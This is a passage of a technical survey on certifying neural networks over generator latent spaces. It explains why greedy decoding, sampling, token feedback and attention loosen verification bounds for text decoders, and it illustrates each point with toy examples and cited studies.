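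The GCERT paper compares its method with DeepG, an earlier method that computes bounds from the formula for rotation. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, GCERT's range for each pixel was 0.075 wide on average and DeepG's was 0.120. A narrower range is better if both methods enclose the same images, but DeepG's ranges enclose every true rotation, whereas GCERT's enclose the rotations that the generator produces. Some of the difference could therefore come from rotations that the generator misses.

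Separate proofs for the rotation segment and the sideways-shift segment also do not cover a digit that is both rotated and shifted. The codes for such digits fill a rectangle, and covering it brings back the original problem.

### Leaving the decoder out of the proof

Many classifiers work in two stages. An encoder e compresses the image x into a code, and a smaller network h, the head, turns the code into a label, so that f(x) = h(e(x)). If a generator uses the same codes, a verifier can bound h directly over the latent region without computing bounds on pixels.

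*Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) builds a framework called AuditAI on this idea. AuditAI trains the classifier and the generator to share a latent space, using a loss with three terms. The first two reward correct labels and good generated images. The third uses bound propagation to find the worst scores the head could give anywhere in a latent region, and penalises the classifier if those scores would produce a wrong label. Each region contains the codes reached by changing the part tied to one attribute, such as the pose of a face, by up to ε.

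They report the verified error, the share of test images for which the proof fails. For a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, it was 2% at ε = 0.5, 12% at ε = 1 and 43% at ε = 2. On 100 classes of ImageNet, a large photo dataset, it rose from 20% at ε = 0.005 to 89% at ε = 0.02. Their headline comparison with pixel-based training is unclear because the introduction gives 88% as the verified accuracy, while the results list 0.88 as the verified error.

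Hanspal and Lomuscio create a latent space inside a classifier by inserting an invertible layer after its early layers, then train a decoder on the resulting codes. To verify a region, they run it backwards through the invertible layer to get a set of internal features, then forwards through the classifier's remaining layers. For the face classifier in the table above, this left as few as 64 activations to verify. VeriNet proved 99 of 100 segments, in less than half a second each on average. The method also worked on ResNet-18 classifiers, whose early layers are not part of the proof. Balls remained difficult to verify. With 32-entry codes, the largest radius at which the method could prove anything was 0.01, where it proved fewer than a tenth of the queries.

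The price of this speed is a gap between the codes and the decoded images. The proof establishes that

h(z) = c for every z in Z.

The classifier re-encodes a decoded image g(z) before classifying it, so it computes h(e(g(z))). The proof covers that image only if e(g(z)) lies in Z. If the encoder exactly inverted the decoder, e(g(z)) would equal z and every image decoded from Z would be covered, but trained encoders and decoders only approximately invert each other.

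Suppose Z allows pose values from −0.5 to 0.5, and the code 0.48 decodes to a face that the encoder maps to 0.53. The certificate does not cover that face. One could certify the head on a wider range, from −0.6 to 0.6, and then prove that decoding and re-encoding never moves a code by more than 0.1. But the second proof would require bounding the whole decoder and encoder, which the method was meant to avoid.

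The mismatch is large enough to matter in practice. Hanspal and Lomuscio decoded the counterexamples that their verifier found and gave the images to the full classifier. It misclassified only 34% of the face images, compared with 70% for clothing and 85% for traffic signs. A short gradient search starting from the false counterexamples usually found a real one nearby, which raised these shares to between 92% and 100%. But even after a successful proof, the classifier could still get a decoded image wrong because of the same mismatch.

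The guarantee is stronger for real photographs. If a photograph x has its code e(x) in Z, then f(x) = h(e(x)) = c, however poor the decoder is. A user could therefore encode each new photograph and rely on the classifier only when the code falls in a certified region. A certificate for the joined decoder and classifier gives no guarantee for real photographs, since it covers only generated images.

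AuditAI proposes a looser check of this kind. It merges the regions around all the training images into one range per attribute, using their average and standard deviation, and ignores the rest of the code. A photograph can pass this check without lying in any certified region, so the guarantee may not cover it.

Small pixel changes can also push a photograph's code out of Z. When Bharadhwaj and colleagues altered the brightness of tower photographs, they classed 96 of 1,000 certified images as vulnerable to attack through small pixel changes. The true number may be lower, because they used a bound-propagation method, which can prove an image safe but cannot show that an attack exists.

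### Putting a generator in place of a camera

A controller's decision affects the next image its camera records, so a useful certificate has to cover a sequence of images. The taxiing study, *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, by Katz, Corso and colleagues, certified whole runs with a generator in place of the aircraft's wing camera. The generator's two latent variables capture differences such as which part of a painted dash is in view.

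They trained a convolutional generator on 10,000 simulator images, reduced to 8 by 16 pixels, from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. Because most verifiers needed simpler networks, they trained a plain ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 units to copy it. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles over every state in the cell and every latent code in a box. They used these angles and the equations of motion to compute which cells the aircraft could reach next.

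Repeating this calculation gave a guarantee for the whole run. If the aircraft starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches an area near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The result was inconclusive for some starts near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn.

The generator often made flawed images near the edges of its latent range, so Katz, Corso and colleagues narrowed the range of both latent variables from between −1 and 1 to between −0.8 and 0.8. This removed 36% of the latent box's area. They found that the change barely reduced how well the generator matched the training images, but the guarantee does not cover images decoded from the removed area.

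Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, identified two places where this procedure loses precision, the first of which is within each step. The procedure bounds the steering angle separately from the aircraft's position and heading, so it loses the link between them, just as intervals lost the link between the toy decoder's two pixels. Cai and colleagues avoid this by adding the equations of motion to the network as a final layer, so that the verifier can track the link. However, the taxiing equations contain a tangent, so the result is infinite if a loose bound lets the angle pass 90 degrees. Their alternative combines an exact analysis of the network with a separate method for the motion, but it works only for networks of moderate size.

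The other loss comes between steps, because the earlier method covers the reachable states with whole grid cells after each step and starts the next step from this larger set. Cai and colleagues instead use unrolling, which chains several copies of the generator, controller and equations of motion into one long network, so the verifier rounds up to whole cells less often. Text decoders also feed their outputs back in, and bounds on them loosen over repeated steps in a related way.

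Unrolling makes each proof bigger because every copy adds its own layers and latent variables. Ten steps of the taxiing system would have 22 inputs instead of four. The latent variables may also take unrelated values at each step, so the proof covers runways whose markings change between steps. Covering these extra cases is safe but makes the property harder to prove.

The gains were still large. On the taxiing system, the earlier method's final set of reachable states was 175% larger than the one from composition and unrolling. Cai and colleagues also studied an emergency braking system with convolutional and transformer layers in the loop and a generator that produces 24 times as many pixel values. The earlier method could not prove any starting state safe for this system, while the new one made a safety analysis possible.

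Both studies fixed the latent region in advance, whereas Giacomarra, Hosseini and Paoletti, in their work on planning models, find the regions to certify. A planner that draws its latent codes only from those certified regions produces only correct plans. Coverage matters less here because the generator's outputs are the plans themselves rather than stand-ins for camera images.

### Measuring what the generator covers

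A generator used in place of real images can produce unrealistic images or miss real ones, and realism is easier to test. Bharadhwaj and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of real and generated chest X-rays and asked which was real. The workers did little better than chance for latent changes up to ε = 1, but were right more than 70% of the time at ε = 4 and above. Certificates for the widest regions therefore cover many unrealistic images. Passing this test is weak evidence that a generator covers the range of real images, since one that made only a single convincing X-ray would pass.

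To measure what is missing, Katz, Corso and colleagues use much the same check as Wong and Kolter, the distance from a real image to its nearest generated neighbour. For a real image o taken in state s, they compute

d(o) = the minimum over z of ‖g(z, s) − o‖.

Let d(o) be the distance from a real image o to the closest image the generator can produce from the latent box. A verifier can compute d(o) by optimising over the whole box, which avoids relying on a search that might miss the closest image. For a chosen distance r, recall is the share of real images with d(o) ≤ r. A distance of 1 is equivalent to turning a single pixel from white to black, though the difference is usually spread over the whole image.

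Measuring recall revealed a serious fault in one of their generators. This plain ReLU network, trained adversarially, produced only views between the painted dashes on the runway. The closest matches it could produce to real images were worse than those from the network trained to copy the convolutional generator, so they used the copy for the proofs. However, they measured recall on the training images, so the figures do not show how well the generator would match a new stretch of runway, different weather or another time of day.

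Hanspal and Lomuscio instead measure distance between codes, which suits a proof that leaves out the decoder. They encode views of an object at intermediate poses and measure how far each code lies from the segment joining the codes of the two extreme poses. The codes lay closer to the segment in the trained latent space than in an untrained one. But a segment has no width, so the certificate doesn't cover a view whose code lies even slightly off it.

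In pixel space too, the certificate doesn't cover real images that are only close to a generated one. Katz, Corso and colleagues suggest addressing this in future work by combining the generator's variations with pixel noise. If a verifier could prove the property for every image within distance r of a decoded one, recall at r would be the share of the measured real images that the certificate covers.

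## How choosing a token defeats the bounds

A text decoder's logits change gradually with the latent code, as an image decoder's pixels do, but the text decoder then picks one token and passes only that token to the classifier. A decoder that outputs a single word is enough to illustrate the effect on the bounds.

Suppose the decoder has a vocabulary of three words and its latent code z is a number between 0 and 1. Real embeddings are long vectors, but here each is a single number.

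| Token | Logit | Range of the logit for z in [0, 1] | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2 − z | [1, 2] | 1.0 |
| fine | 1 + z | [1, 2] | 0.4 |
| bad | 0.5z | [0, 0.5] | −1.0 |

### A jump where two logits tie

Greedy decoding picks "good" when z is below 0.5 and "fine" when z is above it. At z = 0.5 both logits equal 1.5, so the program needs a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the word that comes first in the vocabulary. As z increases from 0 to 1, the embedding of the chosen word stays at 1.0 until z = 0.5, where it drops to 0.4 for the rest of the range. The output is piecewise constant, with a jump wherever the two highest logits tie.

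The value of the highest logit changes continuously, falling from 2 to 1.5 and then rising back to 2. Verifiers can bound such a maximum, and *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) lists max pooling, which takes the largest of several values, among the operations it allows in a network. Argmax instead returns the position of the largest value, which changes abruptly.

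This makes branch and bound less effective. With continuous layers, splitting a box narrows the range of outputs, but here any box with z = 0.5 in its interior produces both 1.0 and 0.4, however small the box is. After twenty halvings, the box is less than a millionth wide, but the two outputs are still 0.6 apart.

Splitting reduces the share of the region left undecided. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses it on controllers that choose one action from a short list. The method adds a layer whose output is negative where the network picks a given action and positive where it doesn't. It then halves each box until its bounds fall on one side of zero or it reaches a set precision. On the toy decoder, this would leave a thin undecided strip around 0.5. In a latent box with many dimensions, the points where tokens tie form a surface, and the number of small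 boxes needed to cover that surface grows exponentially with the dimension.

A line segment is easier to handle. If the logits are piecewise linear, a verifier can compute exactly where the top two tie, much as ExactLine finds the points where a ReLU's input changes sign. Here the difference between the top two logits is 1 − 2z, so cutting the segment at z = 0.5 gives two pieces, and the decoder chooses a single word throughout each.

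*On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation* (Li, Peng and Lin, 2021) studies holes, which are discontinuities in the latent spaces of text autoencoders that harm the models' performance. Better training might remove some holes, but under greedy decoding even a well-trained decoder's output jumps wherever the leading token changes.

### Why argmax is harmless at the end of a classifier

Classifiers also end with an argmax, since the label is the class with the highest score. Verifiers avoid bounding it by looking at the margin,

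m(x) = f_c(x) − max over j ≠ c of f_j(x),

where f_j is the score for class j. If the margin is positive for every input in the set, every input gets label c. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines the verification problem this way. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) describes how to add a last layer that computes the difference between the correct class's score and a rival's. The verifier then needs a lower bound only on a continuous quantity.

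This works because no later layer uses the label. The property to prove is that class c always wins, and if the bounds can't settle that, the verifier returns "unknown" and stops. When the argmax is inside the network, the next layer takes the winning token's embedding as input, so the verifier must supply some set of vectors even when several tokens could win. The composed network f(g(z)) contains both kinds of argmax, and the margin removes only the classifier's.

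Proving, with a margin, that the decoder picks the same token for every z in the region would not be useful. If every code in the region decodes to the same sentence, the certificate covers only that sentence, and running the classifier once would have been enough. The property is also false for the toy decoder, because "good" loses to "fine" above 0.5. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) raises a similar objection to certificates designed for classifiers, which count every change of token as a failure, although many changes are harmless, and ignore each token's effect on the probabilities of all later ones.

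### Keeping every token that could win

A sound rule for the argmax does exist. Let L_i and U_i be the lower and upper bounds on token i's logit over the region. The reachable token set contains every token i for which

U_i ≥ max over k of L_k.

The rule never drops a token that greedy decoding can choose. Suppose greedy decoding chooses token i at some code z. Token i's logit there is at least as high as every other token's, and each of those logits is at least its own lower bound. U_i is therefore at least as high as the largest lower bound.

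In the toy example, the largest lower bound is 1. "Good" and "fine" can both reach 2, so they remain candidates, but "bad" never exceeds 0.5, so the verifier has proved that no code in the region produces it.

The verifier must now pass a set of possible embeddings to the next layer. The most precise choice is the set of just the two embeddings, {0.4, 1.0}, but the verifier then has to run the rest of the network once for each token. To run it only once, the verifier can pass on their convex hull or the smallest box that contains them. Here both are the interval [0.4, 1.0] because each embedding is a single number, but with longer vectors the box can be far larger than the hull.

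The interval [0.4, 1.0] contains 0.7, which is not the embedding of any word. Suppose the classifier accepts an embedding e when

|e − 0.7| − 0.1 > 0.

The score is 0.2 for both "good" and "fine", so the property is true. At 0.7 the score is −0.1, and the verifier returns "unknown". Like the double-exposed face, this point is an average, here of two words. A hull can even include words that the rule has excluded. If only "good" and "bad" were reachable, the hull would run from −1.0 to 1.0 and include the embedding of "fine".

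Researchers who verify controllers have used sets of this kind for several years. A range of steering angles was enough for the taxiing controller in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. If a controller has a short list of actions, the verifier determines which actions are possible in each region. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) does this for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its networks score five manoeuvres every second, from "strong left" to "strong right", and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The chosen manoeuvre also determines which network runs next.

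Their verifier keeps a list of pairs, each consisting of a box of aircraft states and one manoeuvre. If the bounds on the scores allow two manoeuvres, the verifier continues with two pairs. When the list grows too long, it merges nearby boxes, but only if they have the same manoeuvre. The analysis started from 198,764 small boxes and split the difficult ones further. It took about 12 days, proved the system safe for 90.3% of the initial states, and left the other 9.7% undecided.

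*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) follows a similar procedure for real text, though not over a latent region. It certifies answers that a language model bases on retrieved passages, some of which an attacker may have altered. At each step, it adds up each token's probability over the unaltered passages, then uses the gap between the top two totals to determine which tokens an attacker could make the model choose.

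### Why the reachable set grows so large

Clavière and colleagues' verifier can follow each manoeuvre separately because there are only five. It never merges different manoeuvres, so its list needs room for at least one pair per manoeuvre, and they set the limit at exactly five. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) puts the vocabularies of modern language models at around 150,000 tokens, so the same scheme could need that many entries after one token.

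The rule keeps more tokens when the logit bounds are looser. If each logit can lie up to w above or below its value at the centre of the region, the rule keeps every token whose central logit is within 2w of the highest one. When w is 1, it keeps every token at least 14% as probable as the most probable token. When w is 5, that threshold falls to about 1/22,000, and thousands of tokens may qualify.

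Some of this looseness has nothing to do with which token wins. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the argmax nor the softmax probabilities, but it can ruin the intervals. If the toy decoder added 3z to all three logits, they would become

good: 2 + 2z, in [2, 4]; fine: 1 + 4z, in [1, 5]; bad: 3.5z, in [0, 3.5].

The decoder would behave exactly as before. But the upper bound for "bad" is now 3.5, above the largest lower bound of 2, so the rule keeps "bad" and the hull grows to [−1.0, 1.0].

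Bounding the differences between logits, as in a classifier's margin, solves this problem. The logit of "good" minus that of "bad" is 2 − 1.5z with or without the extra 3z, so it is at least 0.5 and "bad" is ruled out again. Comparing every pair of tokens in a vocabulary of 150,000 would take over 11 billion differences. Comparing every token with one strong candidate, such as the winner at the centre of the region, is still sound and takes only 149,999.

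Differences don't remove every unreachable token either. If we add a word "okay" whose logit is always 1.4, "good" beats it when z is below 0.6 and "fine" beats it when z is above 0.4, so "okay" never wins. But the test keeps "okay" because neither rival beats it on the whole region. Splitting the region at 0.5 solves this case, because "good" beats "okay" throughout the lower half and "fine" beats it throughout the upper half.

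### When the decoder samples

If the decoder samples instead of taking the argmax, every word becomes possible at every code. At z = 0 the logits are 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. So the claim that the decoder never writes "bad" is false under sampling, even though the reachable-token rule proves it for greedy decoding.

What one can still prove is a bound on the probability, such as

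for all z in Z, Pr[ the decoder writes "bad" ] ≤ 0.15.

The probability here is over the random draw for each latent code separately, whereas in Mirman and colleagues' bounds it is over the latent codes. A text certificate may involve both kinds of probability.

In the toy decoder, the true probability of "bad" rises from 0.090 at z = 0 to 0.140 at z = 1. A verifier can bound it by using the highest possible logit for "bad" and the lowest for the others:

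e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^1 + e^1) ≈ 0.233.

This bound is loose because no single z produces all three values. But softmax is continuous, so splitting the region tightens the bound. Bounding the two halves separately lowers it to 0.186, and further splits bring it as close to 0.140 as desired.

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to agents that sample their actions from a softmax distribution. For each region of states, they compute lower and upper bounds on the probability of every action, then use these intervals to derive an upper bound on the chance that the agent reaches an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. They report that naive constructions make the intervals too wide to give useful results, so they split the regions repeatedly, using samples to decide where to split.

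Most decoders that sample also have a temperature T, which divides every logit before the softmax. *SpecTr* (Sun, Beirami and colleagues, 2023) treats greedy decoding as the case T = 0. A low temperature makes unlikely words rarer, but it also makes the probabilities change faster near a tie. At T = 0.01, the probability of "good" falls from 99% to 1% as z goes from about 0.477 to 0.523. The function is still continuous, but a verifier needs very small boxes to bound it tightly.

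### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Many decoders remove unlikely tokens before sampling one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

A cut-off can make a property provable again. With k = 2, the toy decoder keeps "good" and "fine" at every z and never writes "bad". The reachable-token rule extends to this case. Token i can survive the cut-off only if U_i is at least the k-th largest lower bound, because otherwise at least k other tokens always have higher logits.

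But a cut-off also adds jumps. In nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, "good" and "fine" have a total probability of 0.91 at z = 0, so the decoder drops "bad". Their total falls below 0.9 at z ≈ 0.13, so the decoder includes "bad" again.

| Decoding rule | Probability of "bad" at z = 0 | At z = 1 | Between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | always 0, but the chosen word jumps at z = 0.5 |
| Sampling, T = 1 | 0.09 | 0.14 | rises continuously |
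| Top-k, k = 2 | 0 | 0 | always 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0 | 0.14 | jumps from 0 to 0.10 at z ≈ 0.13 |

Any box that contains the nucleus threshold has an upper bound of at least 0.10 on "bad", however small splitting makes the box. Top-k has the same problem wherever the tokens ranked k and k + 1 swap places, although they don't swap in the toy example.

### Fixing the random seed

Sampling becomes deterministic if the program always seeds its random number generator with the same value. One way to sample is to draw a uniform random number u_i between 0 and 1 for each token, add the Gumbel noise −ln(−ln u_i) to its logit, and take the argmax. Each token then wins with exactly its softmax probability. With a fixed seed, the noise adds a constant to each logit, so the reachable-token rule applies to the shifted logits.

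Suppose one seed adds 0.1 to "good", 0.5 to "fine" and −0.4 to "bad". The tie moves from z = 0.5 to z = 0.3, and "bad" remains unreachable. If another seed adds −0.2, 0.3 and 2.6, the lowest logit of "bad" is 2.6 and no other word's logit can exceed 2.3, so the decoder outputs "bad" at every z. A certificate for the first seed therefore does not cover the second seed or a service that draws a new seed for each request.

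The certificate must also specify the sampling algorithm. Many programs draw a single number u and pick a token by adding up the probabilities in vocabulary order until the total exceeds u. With the same seed, this method can give a different word than another algorithm would, and the jumps occur at different values of z.

No clever use of the seed can remove the jumps altogether. Sun and colleagues study how to make draws from two probability distributions agree as often as possible, in order to speed up text generation. A small model drafts tokens and a large one accepts or replaces them. The highest possible chance of agreement is

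Σ_i min(p_i, q_i),

where p_i and q_i are the two models' probabilities for token i. The same formula applies to two latent codes. For z = 0 and z = 1 it gives about 0.57, so the decoder must write different words at these codes in at least 43% of draws. For z = 0.49 and z = 0.51 the best chance of agreement is over 99%, whereas greedy decoding always gives different words. Sampling thus replaces a certain jump with a small chance of one, which is useful for bounds on probabilities but not for a claim about every output.

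### What probabilistic verifiers leave out

Two of the existing verifiers for networks with random parts handle problems close to a single decoding step. In *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, Dvijotham and colleagues bound the probability that normally distributed noise n makes a network's output violate one linear constraint. The bound holds for every input x. For a text decoder, x could be the latent code and n the randomness used to sample the token.

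The method first restricts the noise to a box, then finds a linear function of the noise that is at least as large as the violation for every x. The probability that such a function is positive has a simple formula. Suppose the linear function is n − 3 for a single noise variable n, and it holds as a bound for n between −4 and 4. A violation in that range requires n to be at least 3, which has probability 0.00135. Adding the 0.00006 chance that n falls outside the box gives a valid bound of about 0.0014 on the probability of a violation. Gradient descent tunes the box and the linear function to minimize this total.

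The paper mentions machine translation as a motivation, but its experiment uses a small network with three hidden layers of 64 units that predicts points on a curve. The method assumes layers made of linear maps and functions applied to one number at a time, but argmax compares all the logits. The single constraint is also a limitation, because "bad" wins only if it beats both "good" and "fine" in the same draw. Even if one adapted the method to Gumbel noise, a constraint involving only "fine" would give an upper bound of 0.27 on the probability of "bad" over the whole region, nearly twice the true maximum of 0.14.

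In *Make Sure You're Unsure*, Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) can bound softmax probabilities directly. They verify properties of the average softmax output of networks with random weights, including networks that switch off random units on each run. One such property is that the network's average confidence in every label stays low on an unfamiliar image.

Their method splits the problem into one smaller problem per layer, linked by penalty functions. Any choice of these functions gives a valid bound, and the best choice gives the exact answer, though finding it is intractable in general. Taking the probabilities into account can tighten the bound a lot. In one worked example, assuming the worst possible draw gives a bound of 1, while their method gives 0.37. On a large image classifier, they raised a guaranteed score for recognising unfamiliar images from 0% to 29.5%. This is real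 progress in verification, but the guarantee is still weak for users because random guessing would score 50%.

The exact step for the softmax takes time proportional to 3^d for d labels. This is manageable for 10 labels, where 3^d is 59,049, but for 150,000 tokens 3^d has more than 71,000 digits. A coarser bound on the softmax could avoid this computation, but the method would still bound only the average probabilities. A text decoder draws one token and feeds that token's embedding back in, and Berrada and colleagues give no algorithm for a layer that does this.

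More recent probabilistic verifiers have not solved this problem. *BaB-prob* (2025) checks that a network's output is positive with high probability by enclosing each ReLU between linear bounds, but linear bounds around a jump from 1.0 to 0.4 are at least 0.6 apart at the jump, however small the region. Suresh and colleagues conclude that existing verifiers, including that of Berrada and colleagues, cannot handle the combination of random choice, repeated steps and decoding rules in a language model. Suresh and colleagues' own verifier handles this combination, but for one fixed prompt at a time, so it computes the logits exactly and doesn't need to bound them over a region.

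## How feeding tokens back compounds the loss

A text decoder uses each token it chooses as an input when choosing the next, so a verifier has to bound the whole sequence of choices. It can unroll the loop by joining one copy of the network per token, much as Cai and colleagues did for their aircraft controller. Each token then adds more layers, and each layer can loosen the bounds. The number of possible prefixes also multiplies with each token. If the verifier bounds the previous token and the latent code separately, it must also allow for combinations of the two that never occur.

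### A false alarm at the second word

The toy decoder from the previous section shows how an impossible combination can spoil a proof. Its first word is "good" (embedding 1.0) for latent codes z up to 0.5 and "fine" (embedding 0.4) for codes above 0.5. Suppose it then chooses between "indeed" and "not". Write e for the first word's embedding, and let the logit of "not" minus the logit of "indeed" be

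e + z − 1.6.

The decoder writes "not" when this difference is positive, which never happens. If the first word is "good", z is at most 0.5, so the difference, z − 0.6, never exceeds −0.1. If the first word is "fine", the difference is z − 1.2, which never exceeds −0.2. The decoder can therefore produce only "good indeed" and "fine indeed".

An interval verifier tracks only the ranges of e and z, which are [0.4, 1.0] and [0, 1]. Its upper bound on the difference is 1.0 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4, so "not" stays in the reachable token set, and the verifier must also check "good not". If the classifier labels that text negative, the verifier returns "unknown" even though the property is true.

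The 0.4 comes from pairing "good" with z = 1, even though the decoder writes "fine" at that code. If the verifier treats the two words as separate cases, the case for "fine" gives at most −0.2, but the case for "good" still gives 0.4 unless the verifier also records that "good" requires z to be at most 0.5.

Cutting the latent interval at 0.55 removes the false alarm. Below the cut, e + z is at most 1.55, so the difference is negative. Above it, the logit bounds rule out "good", which leaves e = 0.4. The linear bound e ≤ 1.5 − z would also work without a cut, because it holds at every code and gives e + z − 1.6 ≤ −0.1. The false alarm therefore comes from losing the link between the word and the code, not from the jump between words itself. In a real decoder, though, the embedding has hundreds of entries and the latent code has dozens, so good cuts and linear bounds are much harder to find.

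### Bounds that loosen with every step

Bounds also loosen in networks that repeat a step without choosing any tokens. A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and passes a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, give a small example whose state is a single number h. It starts at 0, and each step computes

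new h = ReLU( ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + old h ),

where the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. The first inner ReLU is never larger than the second, so h stays at 0 forever. Intervals miss this because they bound the two inner terms separately, the first by [0, 1] and the second by [0, 2]. Their difference could then be as large as 1, and the verifier adds that 1 at every step. The interval for h grows to [0, 1], then [0, 2], then [0, 3].

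In a text decoder, such growth would enlarge the set of reachable tokens at every step, because looser logit bounds rule out fewer tokens. The box of possible embeddings would then grow too, which would further loosen the logit bounds at the next step.

Hosseini and colleagues avoid the error in their example with a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, each ReLU has a variable that is 0 or 1 depending on which side of zero its input is on. The encoding is exact, but solving the program can take exponential time.

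They compared the two approaches on a simulated lunar lander. A network with two recurrent layers of 32 units chooses one of four actions at each step, and the property limits the lander's tilt after a given number of steps. They tried three limits for each number of steps. Bound propagation alone settled all three for one and two steps, in about a tenth of a second each, but only one of the three for three steps and none after that. Their exact method, which first uses bound propagation to simplify the program, took between 396 and 553 seconds for ten steps. An earlier exact method, which unrolls the network explicitly, exceeded the 10,000-second time limit at six steps.

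The lander resembles a text decoder in that each discrete choice affects the next input, but it has only four actions to choose from.

A verifier can also start with fast bounds and refine them where they are loosest. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) does this for recurrent classifiers by splitting neurons whose input may have either sign into a positive and a negative case. Splitting at an early step is especially useful because an error made there passes through every later step. It also takes more computation, because the verifier must recompute the bounds for all those later steps in both cases.

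Lin and Hong enlarged the allowed perturbation until the ordinary bounds first failed, then checked whether a limited number of splits could make the proof succeed. For a network with 64 hidden units that read small photographs as sequences, splitting worked on 32 of 50 images at 8 steps but only 12 of 50 at 32 steps. For a network with 16 hidden units that read pen strokes, the count fell from 20 at 30 steps to 5 at 45. They explain that a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the error when the error has accumulated over more steps. The counts cover only the perturbations at which the ordinary bounds first fail, so they don't measure how many inputs the verifier can certify overall.

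### Gates and attention

Networks that generate text are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks because they multiply together quantities that each depend on the input. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), for example, is a recurrent network that uses gates to control what its state keeps. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies another value, as in σ(x)·tanh(y), where σ is the sigmoid and both x and y depend on the previous state.

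A verifier needs one plane below the surface σ(x)·tanh(y) and one above it. The surface is neither convex nor concave, and no formula gives the tightest planes. In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), Ryou, Chen and colleagues find the lower plane as follows, and the upper one in the same way.

1. Sample 100 points from the rectangle of possible values of x and y.
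2. Use linear programming to find the plane that stays below the surface at those points with the smallest total gap.
3. Compute the greatest amount by which the plane rises above the surface anywhere in the rectangle, and lower the plane by that amount.
4. Repeat with samples from four triangular parts of the rectangle, which gives five planes in all.
5. Mix the five planes by gradient descent, choosing the weights that most improve the final margin.

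Each plane from step 3 is sound, and so is the mixture in step 5, because a weighted average of planes that lie below the surface also lies below it. The gradient runs backwards through all the time steps, so the verifier adjusts early planes according to their effect on the final answer. In a worked example with a single LSTM cell, the best single planes gave a lower bound of −0.11 on the margin, which is inconclusive, and the mixtures raised the bound to 0.01.

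Ryou and colleagues used this method to certify a spoken-digit classifier with two LSTM layers of 32 units, which reads recordings of about 15 frames. The classifier gives a single label after reading the whole recording, so the verifier never has to bound a label that the network feeds back as input.

Attention involves similar products. An attention layer averages vectors from different positions, using weights computed by a softmax. Suppose it averages two features with fixed values 1 and 2, and each weight lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Bounding the weights separately puts the average between 0.9 and 2.1, although no average of 1 and 2 can exceed 2. Since the weights add up to 1, the true range is 1.3 to 1.7.

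*STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) builds the constraint that softmax outputs sum to 1 into its bounds. It takes the output with the loosest bounds and replaces it with 1 minus the sum of the others. This raised the share of inputs certified on every dataset tested, but it does not remove the looseness that arises when both the features and the weights vary.

In a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so loose bounds on the first token directly affect every later step. The unrolled network is also deep. If a 12-layer decoder writes 20 tokens, the longest path passes through 240 layers, with a discrete choice after every twelfth. Verifiers for transformer classifiers pass through the layers only once.

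### More prefixes and uncertain endings

If three tokens are reachable at every step, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible prefixes after 20 steps. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* considers a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and texts about 100 tokens long, so the number of possible texts has 470 digits.

A verifier can avoid this growth by merging all the possible embeddings at each position into one box. The work then grows only with the length of the text. But merging discards information about which words occur together, such as whether "not" followed "good" or "fine" in the toy example.

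The length of the text may also be uncertain. Suppose the bounds at the second step allow either "indeed" or the end token. The verifier must then check the one-word text "good" and also continue with "good indeed". It can stop unrolling only after proving that every remaining text has ended, or when it reaches a fixed length limit. Loose bounds may leave the end token and thousands of others reachable at the same step, so the verifier has to continue to later steps, where the bounds are usually looser.

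Typical output lengths are a poor guide to the worst case. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Wang, Bunel and colleagues (2019) searched for inputs that made a German-to-English translation model produce overly long outputs. During training, its outputs were at most 50 tokens long. One three-token input made it produce 575 tokens, and many of the long outputs ended by repeating one or a few words again and again.

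Without a length limit, no finite amount of unrolling covers every possible text. Hosseini and colleagues prove that verification over unlimited time is undecidable in general for the systems they study, so no algorithm can settle every case. Verification is still sometimes possible with an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains all the starting states and that no step can leave. If every state in the set is safe, the system stays safe forever. Hosseini and colleagues use such sets to prove that one recurrent controller keeps a pole balanced on a cart indefinitely. For text, it is simpler to include a length limit in the decoding rule and certify the decoder with that limit.

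### Encoding the choice exactly

Wang and colleagues also built a verifier that handles greedy decoding without replacing the chosen token by a box. It describes the whole unrolled decoder as a mixed-integer program. At each step, every token y in the vocabulary has a variable δ_y that must be 0 or 1, and exactly one of these variables is 1. Further constraints ensure that δ_y can be 1 only if token y has the highest logit. The next step then receives

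Σ_y δ_y · emb_y,

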